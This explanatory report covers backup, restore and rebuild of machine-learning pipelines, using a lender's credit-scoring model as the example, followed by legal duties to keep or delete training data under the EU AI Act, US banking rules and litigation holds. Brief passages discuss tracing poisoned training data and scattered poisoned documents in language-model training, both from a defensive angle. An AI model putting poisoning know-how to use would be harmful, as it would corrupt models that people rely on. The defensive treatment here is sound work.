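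AMD recommends logging the full resolved configuration, meaning the settings the program used after filling in its defaults. Suppose the lender relied on its library's default limit on the number of training steps. If a later version changes that default, the same script trains a different model.

The **software environment** is easiest to save as a container image, a single file that holds a program and its libraries. A list of library versions is not enough if the public package index has since removed one of them.

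Random seeds are easy to miss. *TabOmics* (2026), which describes a model for tables of biological measurements, includes the settings and seeds for every stage of training. But nobody can regenerate some of its artificial training tables exactly, because its developers had not yet fixed Python's hash seed. This number affects the order of certain collections, and it changes each time a program starts unless one is set. Saving the generated tables would have avoided the problem.

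**Signing keys** should be stored separately from the backups, because an intruder who reached both could alter a snapshot and sign it again. If the lender loses its private signing key, it can create a new one and still check old signatures with the old public key. For training data, NSA recommends signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, which matters most for archives that must last for decades.

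Recovery instructions have to be readable when the computers are down. *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* (Kim, 2026) lists manuals kept on PCs among the failings in the Daejeon fire.

### Offline and unalterable copies

A live mirror does not replace a backup. If an employee deletes the loan archive by mistake, the mirror deletes its copy seconds later. The Korean committee likewise wants agencies to keep separate backups even if they have a standby system.

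An offline copy is on a disk or tape that isn't connected to anything, so an attacker with a stolen password can't reach it. Someone has to connect it to update it, and it is exposed while it's connected. The lender could alternate between two disks so that one is always disconnected, and keep that one in another city.

An unalterable copy is kept in storage where nobody, including an administrator, can change or delete a file before a set date. New copies can be added automatically every night, so the latest is less likely than a disk to be months out of date. But the storage also preserves poisoned records, and the lender can't delete a file early even if the law requires it.

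Backups also have to cover a longer period than an intrusion might stay hidden. If the lender keeps daily copies for 30 days and discovers that someone has been altering its records for six months, every copy it has will include alterations. Keeping one snapshot a month for ten years would take up 1.2 terabytes and cost $288 a year at the price assumed above. The next two sections discuss how long the lender may legally keep these snapshots.

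### Testing a restore

A copy can't be relied on as a backup until someone has restored it. The backup program may have skipped a folder for two years, the disk may have decayed, or the only person who knew the decryption password may have left. In all three cases, the program can still report success every night. A matching hash rules out decay, but it doesn't show that anyone can decrypt the file or that the software to read it still runs.

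The lender could test its backups like this:

1. An employee who did not set up the backups takes a blank computer with no access to the lender's network.
2. Using only the written instructions, the employee fetches the backup disk and the keys.
3. The employee decrypts the files and compares their hashes with the signed manifest.
4. The employee runs the whole pipeline and tests the resulting model.
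5. The employee records how long each step took and everything that was missing.

Copying 10 gigabytes takes minutes and training takes an hour, so the lender can test everything in a day. Copying G-Drive back over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would have taken about eight days. An owner with that much data can test a random sample more often than the whole. If 1% of the files are damaged, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

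A realistic drill also tests people. South Korea decided to require every public body with a disaster recovery system to run a live drill at least once a year. The committee took Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power as its model, which cut power to its own headquarters without warning. A company representative told the committee that such drills need the support of the person in charge because they interrupt services.

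Other official guidance gives similar advice. In *Data Backup and Disaster Recovery*, the Washington State Auditor's Office asks agencies to keep reliable backups and have a plan to restore their most important systems quickly. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes recovery one of the six functions in its Cybersecurity Framework, which calls for checking a backup's integrity before restoring from it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, is a draft version of the framework for AI.

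### The lender's rebuild, step by step

Suppose a fire destroys the lender's servers but not the backup disk in another city. The lender first puts a saved copy of its approved scoring model on a rented server, so that it can go on making loans. It then rebuilds the rest of the chain:

1. The head of modelling decides how similar a retrained model must be to the old one. The new machines have different processors, so identical weights are unlikely. The target is the same accuracy within the usual spread, with no more than 0.5% of decisions changed, the rate assumed earlier for ordinary retraining. Setting the limit before anyone has seen the results removes the temptation to accept whatever comes out.
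2. Engineers install the new machines from a signed system image and issue new credentials. They take the public keys from a safe and not from the backup disk, since someone who had tampered with the disk could have replaced the keys on it too.
3. They check the manifest's signature, then hash the raw data and compare the result with the recorded hash, a1f3. If it doesn't match, they try the other disk. They also list the loans that ended after the last backup and recover those outcomes from bank records.
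4. They rerun the cleaning code on the backed-up data. The output should have the hash 5be2, but it comes out as 7d20. A comparison with the saved cleaned data shows that every value is the same, but a newer library has written 3450 as 3450.0. The engineers switch to the saved software environment and get 5be2. Labelling then gives the recorded hashes for the training and test sets.
5. They retrain the model with the saved settings and seeds. Its hash differs from the old model's, e6b1, but the weights agree to six digits.
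6. They run both models on the same 100,000 held-back applications. Each catches 62.1% of defaults, and they disagree about 30 applicants. The engineers check whether those 30 have anything in common, such as an employer or a region.
7. They write down every difference from the original run, with its cause. Here these are the processors and the 30 changed decisions. The newly recovered loans are not in this run, because adding them would have made the two models harder to compare. They go into the next one.
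8. Two people approve the model and sign it. Its manifest names the old model as its predecessor. The engineers then make a new backup and test it.

For a language model, step 6 should also include the full round of security tests that the reruns by Chang and colleagues showed to be necessary.

If no copy of the old scoring model had survived, the lender could recover it from the log of applications and scores. Each logged score p gives one equation:

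ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

The applicant's details supply the x values, so the only unknowns are the constant b and the 50 weights. If the log contains the exact scores, 51 sufficiently varied applications would be enough to solve for all 51 unknowns. If the scores were rounded, the lender could estimate the unknowns by finding the best fit over thousands of applications. A language model has far too many weights for this, but its owner can still use logged answers to judge a replacement.

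### Rebuilding after tampering

After an intrusion, the lender should copy the affected machines before wiping them, because they may hold the only evidence of what the intruder did. It should also cancel every credential that was on them. It then has to work out which data and models are clean.

Suppose the lender bought 50,000 loan histories from a broker, added them to its data on 10 March, and discovers on 1 September that many of them are false. It searches its attestations for every step that used the broker's file and marks the outputs of those steps. It then does the same for every step that used those outputs, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. The table shows the result.

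| Item | Made from | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot A, 1 March | The lender's own loans | Keep, as the last clean snapshot |
| Snapshot B, 10 March | Snapshot A and the broker's file | Set aside as evidence |
| Snapshot C, 1 July | Snapshot B and 40,000 newly finished loans | Set aside, but keep the new loans |
| Scoring model 1 | Snapshot A | Return to service if still accurate |
| Scoring model 2 | Snapshot B | Withdraw |
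| Scoring model 3 | Snapshot C | Withdraw |
| Loan-limit model | The lender's own loans and scores from scoring model 2 | Withdraw and retrain |

The loan-limit model learned from the scores of a model that used the broker's records, so the false records may have affected it indirectly, even though it never used them itself. The NSA warns that bad data can compromise both the models trained on it and any models built on those, and advises organisations to track the training data behind each line of models. The search should also cover artificial records generated from snapshot B and any test set drawn from that snapshot.

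An item on the list isn't necessarily harmful. A model trained on two million records, 50,000 of them doubtful, may behave almost normally. But the lender can retrain in an hour, so it has little reason to check whether the doubtful records did any damage. A laboratory facing a $100 million rerun would check before retraining.

The search also fails wherever someone skipped the record-keeping. If an analyst copied snapshot B to a laptop and trained a model there, no attestation exists. Scanning every disk for the snapshot's hash would find an exact copy, but not a copy with a row deleted.

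The lender should start from snapshot A and use its append-only storage to reapply every signed addition since then except the broker's. Restoring the snapshot alone would lose the 40,000 good loans that ended later.

After an intrusion, the lender may not know when the intruder first changed the data. Suppose the earliest suspicious login is on 3 May, but the logs begin on 1 April. The intruder could have arrived before the logs began, so the lender can't assume that its April snapshot is clean. It can compare old snapshots, because the outcome of a finished loan should almost never change. If 600 finished loans switched from "defaulted" to "repaid" between the February and March snapshots, with no signed corrections, the tampering had begun by March. The February snapshot is then the latest that might be clean. This comparison would miss loans that the intruder falsified when staff first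 entered them, so the lender should also check a sample of outcomes against bank payments.

In the final test after a fire, the new model should agree with the old one, but after tampering, close agreement with the compromised model would be a bad sign. The lender should therefore compare the new model with scoring model 1. It can still use the compromised models to find people they harmed. If 2,000 people apply each week, about 50,000 applied between 10 March and 1 September. The lender can score them all again and have staff review only the cases where the decision changes.

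### How many checkpoints to keep

Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint for every 100 steps of Open-1B. A checkpoint that can resume training, which *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, calls a training state, includes the optimiser's running averages. A common optimiser keeps two for each weight. With the weight itself, that makes three numbers of four bytes each, or 12 bytes per weight, so for a model of Open-1B's size:

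1.61 billion × 12 bytes ≈ 19.3 gigabytes per checkpoint

A run of N steps with a checkpoint every s steps needs N/s checkpoints, rounded up. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, Open-1B's 80,957-step run needs 810 checkpoints, which take up about 16 terabytes.

The alternative is to keep fewer checkpoints and recompute the states in between. One H100 GPU takes about 15 minutes to replay a step of Open-1B. The table assumes $2 per GPU-hour and the same storage price as before. The last column gives the average cost of recovering the state at a randomly chosen step, which is the cost of replaying half the gap between checkpoints.

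| Checkpoint every | Checkpoints | Storage | Storage cost per year | Cost to recover one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 810 | 15.6 TB | $3,760 | $25 |
| 1,000 steps | 81 | 1.6 TB | $380 | $250 |
| 10,000 steps | 9 | 0.2 TB | $40 | $2,500 |

Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 costs about $3,380 more a year, but it cuts $225 from the cost of recovering the training state at a given step. The extra checkpoints pay for themselves if someone needs such a state more than 15 times a year, which is plausible while auditors are checking the run but not five years later. The owner could keep every checkpoint at first and delete nine out of ten after the audits.

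Recomputing a deleted checkpoint restores the same state only if the training run is exactly repeatable. Most large models' runs aren't, so deleting a checkpoint destroys that stage of the model's history. The owner of such a run should keep more checkpoints than the table suggests. Each checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights would take 12 terabytes, so storing 810 of them would cost about $2.3 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of a $100 million training run, but every late checkpoint is another copy of the model that a thief could steal. Saving only the weights takes a third of the space and still lets the owner test earlier versions of the model.

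After tampering, how much retraining checkpoints save depends on when the bad data entered training. If all of it had entered Open-1B's training at step 60,030, Gensyn could have restarted from step 60,000 and repeated only the last 26% of the run, which would take about 8 days instead of 29.5. But developers usually shuffle their data. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random through the run, the first would appear at around step 320 on average, and Gensyn would have to repeat nearly the whole run.

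### When nobody kept records

Suppose the lender still uses an old scoring model for car loans. The analyst who trained it has left, and all that remains is the model file, several versions of the data and an undated script. The lender wants to know how the analyst made the model.

It can test each possibility. For a simple scoring formula, the right combination of data and rules should reproduce the old weights almost exactly. For example, counting a loan as a default after 90 days might give a weight of 0.80 on missed payments, while counting it after 60 days gives 0.67. If the old model's weight is 0.80, the analyst probably used 90 days. A match on all the weights would be strong evidence.

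Retraining a large language model and comparing the weights doesn't work as a check, because even a correct rerun gives different weights. The model's owner can still verify individual parts if their hashes or old copies survive. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026), a study of how to add facts to a language model, describes a processed stream of 247,290 tokens that was kept and later rebuilt exactly from the public raw text. The study could not establish which program had originally produced the stream, which software versions had been used, or how its artificial facts had been created. An exact match therefore establishes what the data was, even if nobody finds the original program.

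Sometimes the data survives but its metadata is lost. The NSA treats missing metadata as a security risk because people can't interpret data correctly without knowing its structure and how it was collected. A column headed "income" might be monthly or yearly, before or after tax. The lender could find out by comparing the column with surviving payslips.

The lender should label whatever it works out as a reconstruction, with the current date and the evidence for each entry. If someone later finds the analyst's notes, they will know which entries to correct. If there is too little evidence to explain the old model, the lender should stop trying and train a new one with full records.

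### Parts that someone else holds

The lender can't back up a language model that runs on the vendor's servers. Vendors regularly retire old models, so the lender has to prepare before the notice arrives. It can save its instructions to the model, record which model version produced each reading, and keep a set of test payslips with the correct figures. It can also ask for a minimum notice period in the contract. If the vendor supplies the model as files, the lender can ask for the right to keep using them after the vendor stops supporting the model. Another option is escrow, in which a third party holds the files and releases them if the vendor withdraws the model or closes.

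During the notice period, the lender should run the old model and its replacement on the same payslips. Suppose they disagree on 150 out of 5,000, and staff find that the old model was right on 40 of these, the new one on 90 and neither on 20. Among those 150 payslips, the new model made 60 errors and the old one made 110. Staff should also check a sample of the payslips on which the models agreed, in case both made the same mistake.

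Replacing a language model with one that reads payslips more accurately can still make loan decisions worse, because the scoring model was trained on incomes as the old model read them. If the old model left out overtime and the new one includes it, applicants' recorded incomes will rise although their finances haven't changed, and the scoring model will underestimate their risk. The lender could instruct the new model to leave out overtime. If it still has the archived payslip images, it could instead have the new model reread them and retrain the scoring model on the results. In either case, it should keep the old model's readings, because nobody can reproduce them once that model is retired.

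**Vanished web data** is a similar problem for the developers of language models. A dataset of web addresses shrinks as sites close. If 3% of the pages disappeared each year, 86% would be left after five years, and the missing ones would probably not be a random sample. A stored hash can confirm that a copy from an archive or another laboratory matches the original. A developer who finds no matching copy should record the page as missing rather than accept whatever is at the address now, since a stranger may have bought the domain. Saving the text at the time of training is safest, where the law allows it.

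**Labels from a departed contractor** may survive without the instructions behind them. Suppose a contractor recorded the correct income for 10,000 of the lender's test payslips, then went out of business. The lender can have its own staff relabel 500 of them without seeing the contractor's answers. If the staff's labels match the contractor's on 470, the agreement rate is 94%, give or take about two percentage points. The 30 disagreements are more informative than the rate. If 24 of them involve overtime, the contractor was probably following an overtime rule that the lender had never written down. The lender can then record the rule and apply it to new payslips. If the labels themselves are lost, the lender has to label a new set and retest its current language model on it.

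## When the law requires training data to be kept

The lender has business reasons to keep its loan histories, and it may also have a legal duty to do so. But most laws that appear to require keeping training data actually require something narrower.

A law can require a company to keep the training data itself, which for the lender means the two million loan histories. It can require only a description of the data, perhaps ten pages on where the loans came from and how analysts cleaned and labelled them. It can require operating logs, which record what the finished model did with each application. It can also require the company to keep anything relevant to a lawsuit or investigation, from one loan record to an engineer's emails. If the lender keeps the description and deletes the loan histories, it complies with a law that requires only a description, but nobody can check whether the description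 was true.

### The EU AI Act after the July 2026 amendments

Suppose the lender operates in the European Union. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring of individuals. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 27 July 2026 to postpone those duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names credit assessment among the postponed uses but warns companies against treating the change as a broad pause.

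A system already in use before its start date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The lender's current scoring model would therefore remain exempt after December 2027 if the lender left it unchanged. Retraining is harder to judge. A new model trained on newer loans, with the same 50 weights, might not count as a significant change of design, while adding 20 new facts about each applicant probably would.

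The lender might also argue that such a simple formula isn't an AI system, since the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some uses of logistic regression. It would be unwise to destroy records relying on that argument.

Under the Act, a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, and a company that uses a system is a deployer. The lender is both for its scoring model, so it has both sets of duties.

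**Article 10** covers the quality of training, validation and testing data. Developers use validation data to compare versions of a model during training. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires a provider to manage the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and possible biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article sets no retention period. The 2026 amendments replaced its paragraph on using sensitive personal data to look for bias with a new Article 4a, which requires that data to be deleted, as the next section explains.

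Article 17 comes closer to requiring that training data be kept. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, lists "data retention" among the procedures that a provider must put in writing. The lender therefore needs a retention policy, but the article doesn't specify its content, so even a policy of deleting everything after a year would count. If EU financial services law already regulates the lender's internal governance, following those rules satisfies this part of Article 17.

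The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes into use and then keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized companies, and now also slightly larger ones called small mid-caps, may use a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the full contents. For training data, it requires datasheets with a general description of each dataset, its provenance, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how staff labelled and cleaned it. For testing, it requires the main characteristics of the test data, the measures of accuracy, the test logs, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

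All of that only describes the training data. The lender's datasheet might state that the training set has the hash c83a and holds two million loans, that 8% of them ended in default, and that a loan counts as in default when it is 90 days late. The datasheet doesn't have to include any of the loan records.

**Article 18** sets the period. A provider must keep five kinds of document available to the authorities until ten years after the system went on the market or into service. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* lists them:

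- the technical documentation
- the documentation of the quality management system
- any changes approved by notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems
- any decisions and other documents that those bodies issued
- the declaration that the system conforms to EU law

The ten years run from the start of use. If the lender puts a new model into service on 1 February 2028 and retires it in 2030, it must keep the documents until 1 February 2038. If it uses the same model for 12 years, the Article 18 period ends while the model is still making decisions, although Article 11 still requires up-to-date documentation. Each EU country must also set rules for keeping the documents available if a provider goes bankrupt within the ten years.

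Regulated financial institutions keep the technical documentation with their other financial records. The Act doesn't specify whether the retention period set by financial law then replaces the ten-year period, so these institutions should keep the documentation for whichever period is longer.

**Articles 12 and 19** cover logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, so the lender has to choose its own. Sensible fields would be the application number, the model version, the facts used in the formula, the score and the time.

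Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. For a credit model, an appropriate period is probably several years. If most of a lender's loans last three years and it deletes its logs after six months, it can't use them to check whether the applicants it scored as safe repaid. Once the loans end, the logged applications and their outcomes become the next training set, so the rule on logs may preserve some future training data for a while, even though it doesn't cover the data used to train the current model.

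### Whether a right of access implies a duty to keep

Nothing in Articles 10 to 19 expressly requires a provider to keep its training data. The argument that it must do so anyway starts from Article 74, which sets out the powers of market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the Act. For the lender, this will normally be the national financial supervisor. The argument runs as follows:

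1. The authorities may demand full access to the training, validation and testing datasets that a provider used to develop a high-risk system.
2. They may do so years after the system went into use.
3. A provider can't give access to data it has deleted.
4. If an authority has a right of access to something, the provider has a duty to keep it in case the authority asks.
5. The provider must therefore keep its datasets, and for ten years, since that is how long it must keep the documents about them.

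The text supports the first premise almost word for word. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Article 74* grants the authority "full access" to the datasets and documentation, through a remote connection if necessary, as long as the access is relevant and limited to what the authority needs for its tasks. The amendments did not postpone this article. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, and that date covers Article 74. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the power applies to little before then.

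The second premise is also reasonable, because paragraph 12 contains no time limit. The third is obvious. Nearly all the disagreement is about the fourth.

One argument for this reading is that a right of access would be of little use if a provider could defeat it by deleting the data as soon as training ended, and EU courts usually prefer a reading that makes a rule effective. The paragraph also refers to the datasets "used for the development" of the system and makes no exception for datasets the provider no longer has.

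The next paragraph of Article 74 also supports this reading. An authority may see a system's source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have failed to settle the matter. Those checks are hard to carry out if the data no longer exists.

A provider also has to demonstrate on request that its system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 10's requirement that its data be as free of errors as possible. A description of the data can't always show this. Suppose someone changed 250 of the lender's two million loans from "defaulted" to "repaid". The default rate in the datasheet would move from 8% to 7.99%. A supervisor couldn't notice the change from the datasheet alone, but with the data it could compare the recorded outcomes with bank payments.

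The case against a duty to keep datasets begins with Article 18, which lists what must be kept for ten years and does not include them. The legislators were just as explicit about other retention duties, for logs in Articles 19 and 26 and for certificates held by importers in Article 23. Article 74 names documentation and datasets separately, so the legislators evidently did not think of one as part of the other. A court might well conclude that they left datasets out of Article 18 on purpose.

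The 2026 amendments strengthen the argument that providers of high-risk systems have no general duty to keep their datasets. Lawmakers reopened Articles 10, 11 and 17 without adding such a duty. They did add Article 75a, which lets the AI Office, the Commission's own AI supervisor, order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. The Office would have less need for this power if every provider of a high-risk system already had to keep its datasets. The power isn't conclusive evidence, because it also covers systems that aren't high-risk and data other than training data. It applies to AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and to very large online platforms and search engines. The first category excludes financial institutions' systems supervised under Article 74, so the AI Office could not normally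 send the lender such an order.

The phrase "data retention" in Article 17 doesn't support the argument either. It appears in a list of operations that a provider performs on data before, and for the purpose of, putting a system on the market, which fits a rule about orderly development better than a rule about archiving.

Other EU product law does not clearly impose a duty to keep training data either. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, explain that the general Market Surveillance Regulation applies wherever the AI Act has no specific rule. That regulation lets authorities demand documents and data from companies, but a power to demand data does not by itself require companies to keep it.

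Official guidance had not resolved the question by the time the amendments passed. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) reported in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 covered only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties would follow. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed guidelines on high-risk requirements and on providers' obligations among those planned for 2026. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not on Articles 18 or 74, so even the finished guidelines may not answer the question.

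The case against a general ten-year duty to keep training data is the stronger one. Even someone who accepts the fourth premise has no good reason to take the ten years from an article that doesn't mention datasets. But that doesn't mean a provider can safely delete everything. Once an authority has asked for a dataset, deleting it would clearly obstruct the request. A provider that deleted it earlier must still prove that its system complies, which will be harder without the data.

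Keeping a sample would help only partly. If the lender kept a random 1% of its loans, a supervisor could estimate the overall error rate fairly well from those 20,000 records. But the sample would contain only two or three of the 250 altered loans, and nobody could retrain the model from it. The most defensible course is to keep the exact dataset at least while the model is in use, where data protection law allows it, and to record the reasons for the retention period.

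### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. Most large language models are general-purpose models. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026.

Article 53 requires the developer of such a model to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* sets out the contents, which depend on the model's size and risk. They include the type and provenance of the training data and how the developer selected and cleaned it. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content and give some technical information to companies that build on the model. Developers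 of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

Article 53 sets no retention period, but developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Companies that sign its transparency chapter promise to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. Like Article 18, this promise covers the documentation but not the training data.

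Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Unlike Article 74, neither article names training datasets. The argument for an implied duty to keep them is therefore weaker for a general-purpose model than for the lender's scoring model, although the general-purpose model's data is far harder for an outsider to reconstruct.

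### Models that someone else built

When a company buys a model, its duties depend on what it does with the model. If the lender had bought a finished credit-scoring system, the seller would be the provider and would have to keep the documentation for ten years. The lender, as deployer, would have to keep only the logs under its control.

Under Article 25, a buyer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is. For example, if the lender used a general-purpose chatbot to decide which applicants should get a loan, it would become the provider of a high-risk system it had not built.

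In such a case, the amended article requires the original company to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the company has clearly specified in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The lender should check the vendor's terms for this restriction before it builds anything.

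The lender's language model doesn't decide on loans, but the scoring model depends on figures it produces, so the language model is best treated as a component of the high-risk system. Article 25 then requires the lender and the vendor to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the lender needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components don't have to sign such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The amendments also added fines for companies that fail to meet these duties.

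Neither kind of help expressly includes handing over training data, and the Act preserves trade secrets when an original provider assists a new one. The financial supervisor may ask the lender for the datasets behind its credit-scoring system, but the lender has never seen the ones behind its language model. It can show its own test payslips, its contract and the vendor's description of the data. Annex IV requires that description in some form, because the documentation has to explain how the provider used other companies' pre-trained systems.

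The lender could narrow the gap with a contract that requires the vendor to keep its data descriptions for ten years, give notice before deleting any dataset behind the version the lender uses, and let a supervisor inspect confidential material directly. A small lender has little bargaining power, though. The vendor would probably resist giving notice before deleting web text it has licensed or collected at scale, but an agreement to keep the descriptions should be easier to get.

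### Medical devices, banks and American lenders

Other regulated industries had retention rules long before the AI Act, but few of them cover training data as such.

| Rule | What to keep | How long | Does it reach training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 10(8) | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity, certificates | 10 years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 for implants | Not by name |
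| US Quality Management System Regulation for medical devices | Quality records, including design records | The device's lifetime, and at least 2 years from release | Not by name |
| EU Capital Requirements Regulation, Articles 176 and 180 | Data behind a bank's internal credit ratings | No fixed period, but default estimates need at least 5 years of history | Largely, for banks that use such models to set their capital |
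| US Regulation B | Consumer credit applications and the information used to judge them | 25 months after telling the applicant the decision | The applications, but not the loans' outcomes |

The medical device rules resemble Article 18, but their retention period starts later. If a company sells scanners with the same diagnostic model until 2035, the EU device rule requires it to keep the documents until 2045, whereas the AI Act's ten years start when the system first goes on the market. High-risk medical AI will come under both laws from August 2028. However, the 2026 amendments let the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection, and it must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. Those articles include Article 18, so device makers may have one retention rule instead of two.

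Banking law comes closest to a duty to keep training data. With its supervisor's permission, a bank may use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs to cover losses. Article 176 requires such a bank to collect and store the data it used to sort retail loans into risk groups, its estimates of default, and which borrowers defaulted. The lender's training set contains much the same facts. The bank also needs at least five years of history from at least one source to estimate the probability of default. A lender that doesn't calculate its capital this way has no such duty, even if its scoring formula is identical.

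American guidance on banks' use of models has been less specific. The 2011 version, issued by the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its limits are. It gave no retention period and did not require banks to keep the original dataset.

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does require lenders to keep individual records. But it was designed for checking decisions, so the retention period can end before a loan does. If an applicant takes out a five-year loan, the lender may delete the application after 25 months, almost three years before it knows whether the borrower repaid in full. It can then never match the application with its final outcome, so it loses a training example while obeying the law. Under the official commentary, a lender that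 decides purely by computer also has to keep only the items it entered into the system, not the rest of the application form.

If the lender learns that an enforcement agency is investigating it, the same regulation requires it to keep the relevant records until the matter is finally resolved. Applicants generally have five years to sue under the Act, so a lender that deletes everything after 25 months may have no records left to defend itself with.

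### Litigation holds

A litigation hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything relevant to a lawsuit. In American federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a company reasonably expects to be sued, which may be months before anyone files a claim. The duty overrides the company's ordinary deletion schedule and usually lasts until the case ends or the court releases the company.

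Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence that a company should have kept and cannot replace. If the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and the loss harmed the other side, a judge can order measures to remedy the harm. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

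*The New York Times*'s December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI shows how far a legal hold can extend. The newspaper alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on millions of articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce some of them. Users' conversations could therefore be evidence, but OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to remove and those it might have to delete under privacy laws. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, including, for example, a chat deleted on 1 June that the user would normally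 have expected to be gone by early July.

In November 2024, in the same litigation, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased the results of the lawyers' searches through its training datasets. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could not use it to tell where OpenAI had used the newspaper's articles in building its models. They had to repeat work that had taken more than a week of staff and computer time. An adequate backup would have had to preserve the folder structure and file names as well as the files, because they were part of the evidence.

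The courts combined the newspaper's case with claims by a group of authors, who raised the more serious question of why OpenAI had deleted two datasets of books in 2022, a year before the first author sued. The books came from Library Genesis, a website that distributes pirated copies. OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because they weren't being used, then argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. Deleting old data is often legitimate, but a company that can't produce a written reason from the time may have to argue about its motives years later.

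For the lender, a hold might begin with a letter from a lawyer whose client believes the scoring model discriminates against part-time workers. The lender should do four things that day:

1. Identify the model version that scored the client, using the log, and the dataset that trained it, using the manifest.
2. Suspend every automatic deletion that could affect them, including the rotation of old backups.
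3. Preserve the client's application, the dataset, the code, the test reports and any emails about part-time workers, with a hash of each file.
4. Record who decided what to preserve and why, and review the hold regularly so that it doesn't continue after the dispute ends.

A targeted hold is better than suspending deletion in every system. If the manifest shows that the model was trained on one snapshot, the lender can preserve that snapshot and keep deleting other data on schedule. Without a manifest, it might have to keep every version of its loan histories because it couldn't tell which one was used for training.

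### What the lender has to keep

The table assumes that the lender puts a new scoring model into service in the EU after 2 December 2027 and also lends in the United States. Data protection law may shorten some of the periods in the last column.

| Item | Legal source | Minimum period | What the lender should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan histories used for training and testing | AI Act, Article 74, by disputed inference | None stated | Keep the exact snapshots while the model is in use, with written reasons for any longer period |
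| Datasheets, test reports and other technical documentation | AI Act, Articles 11 and 18 | 10 years from the start of use | Archive a signed set for each version of the model |
| Retention policy | AI Act, Article 17, or financial governance rules | 10 years from the start of use if it is part of the Article 17 documentation | Set a period for each dataset and name the person responsible |
| Logs of applications and scores | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | 6 months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it | Keep them until the loans' outcomes are known |
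| Description of the language model's training data | AI Act, Article 25, through the vendor's contract | Whatever the contract provides | Ask for 10 years and notice of any deletion |
| American loan applications | Regulation B | 25 months after telling the applicant the decision | Consider five years, the usual deadline for a lawsuit |
| Anything relevant to an expected lawsuit or an investigation | Litigation hold, or an authority's request | Until the matter ends | Suspend deletion the same day, for the relevant files only |

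## When training data must be deleted, and how to reconcile the two duties

EU data protection law limits how long the lender may keep its loan histories. The main text is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, so it covers all two million loan histories.

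### Storage limits, purposes and the right to erasure

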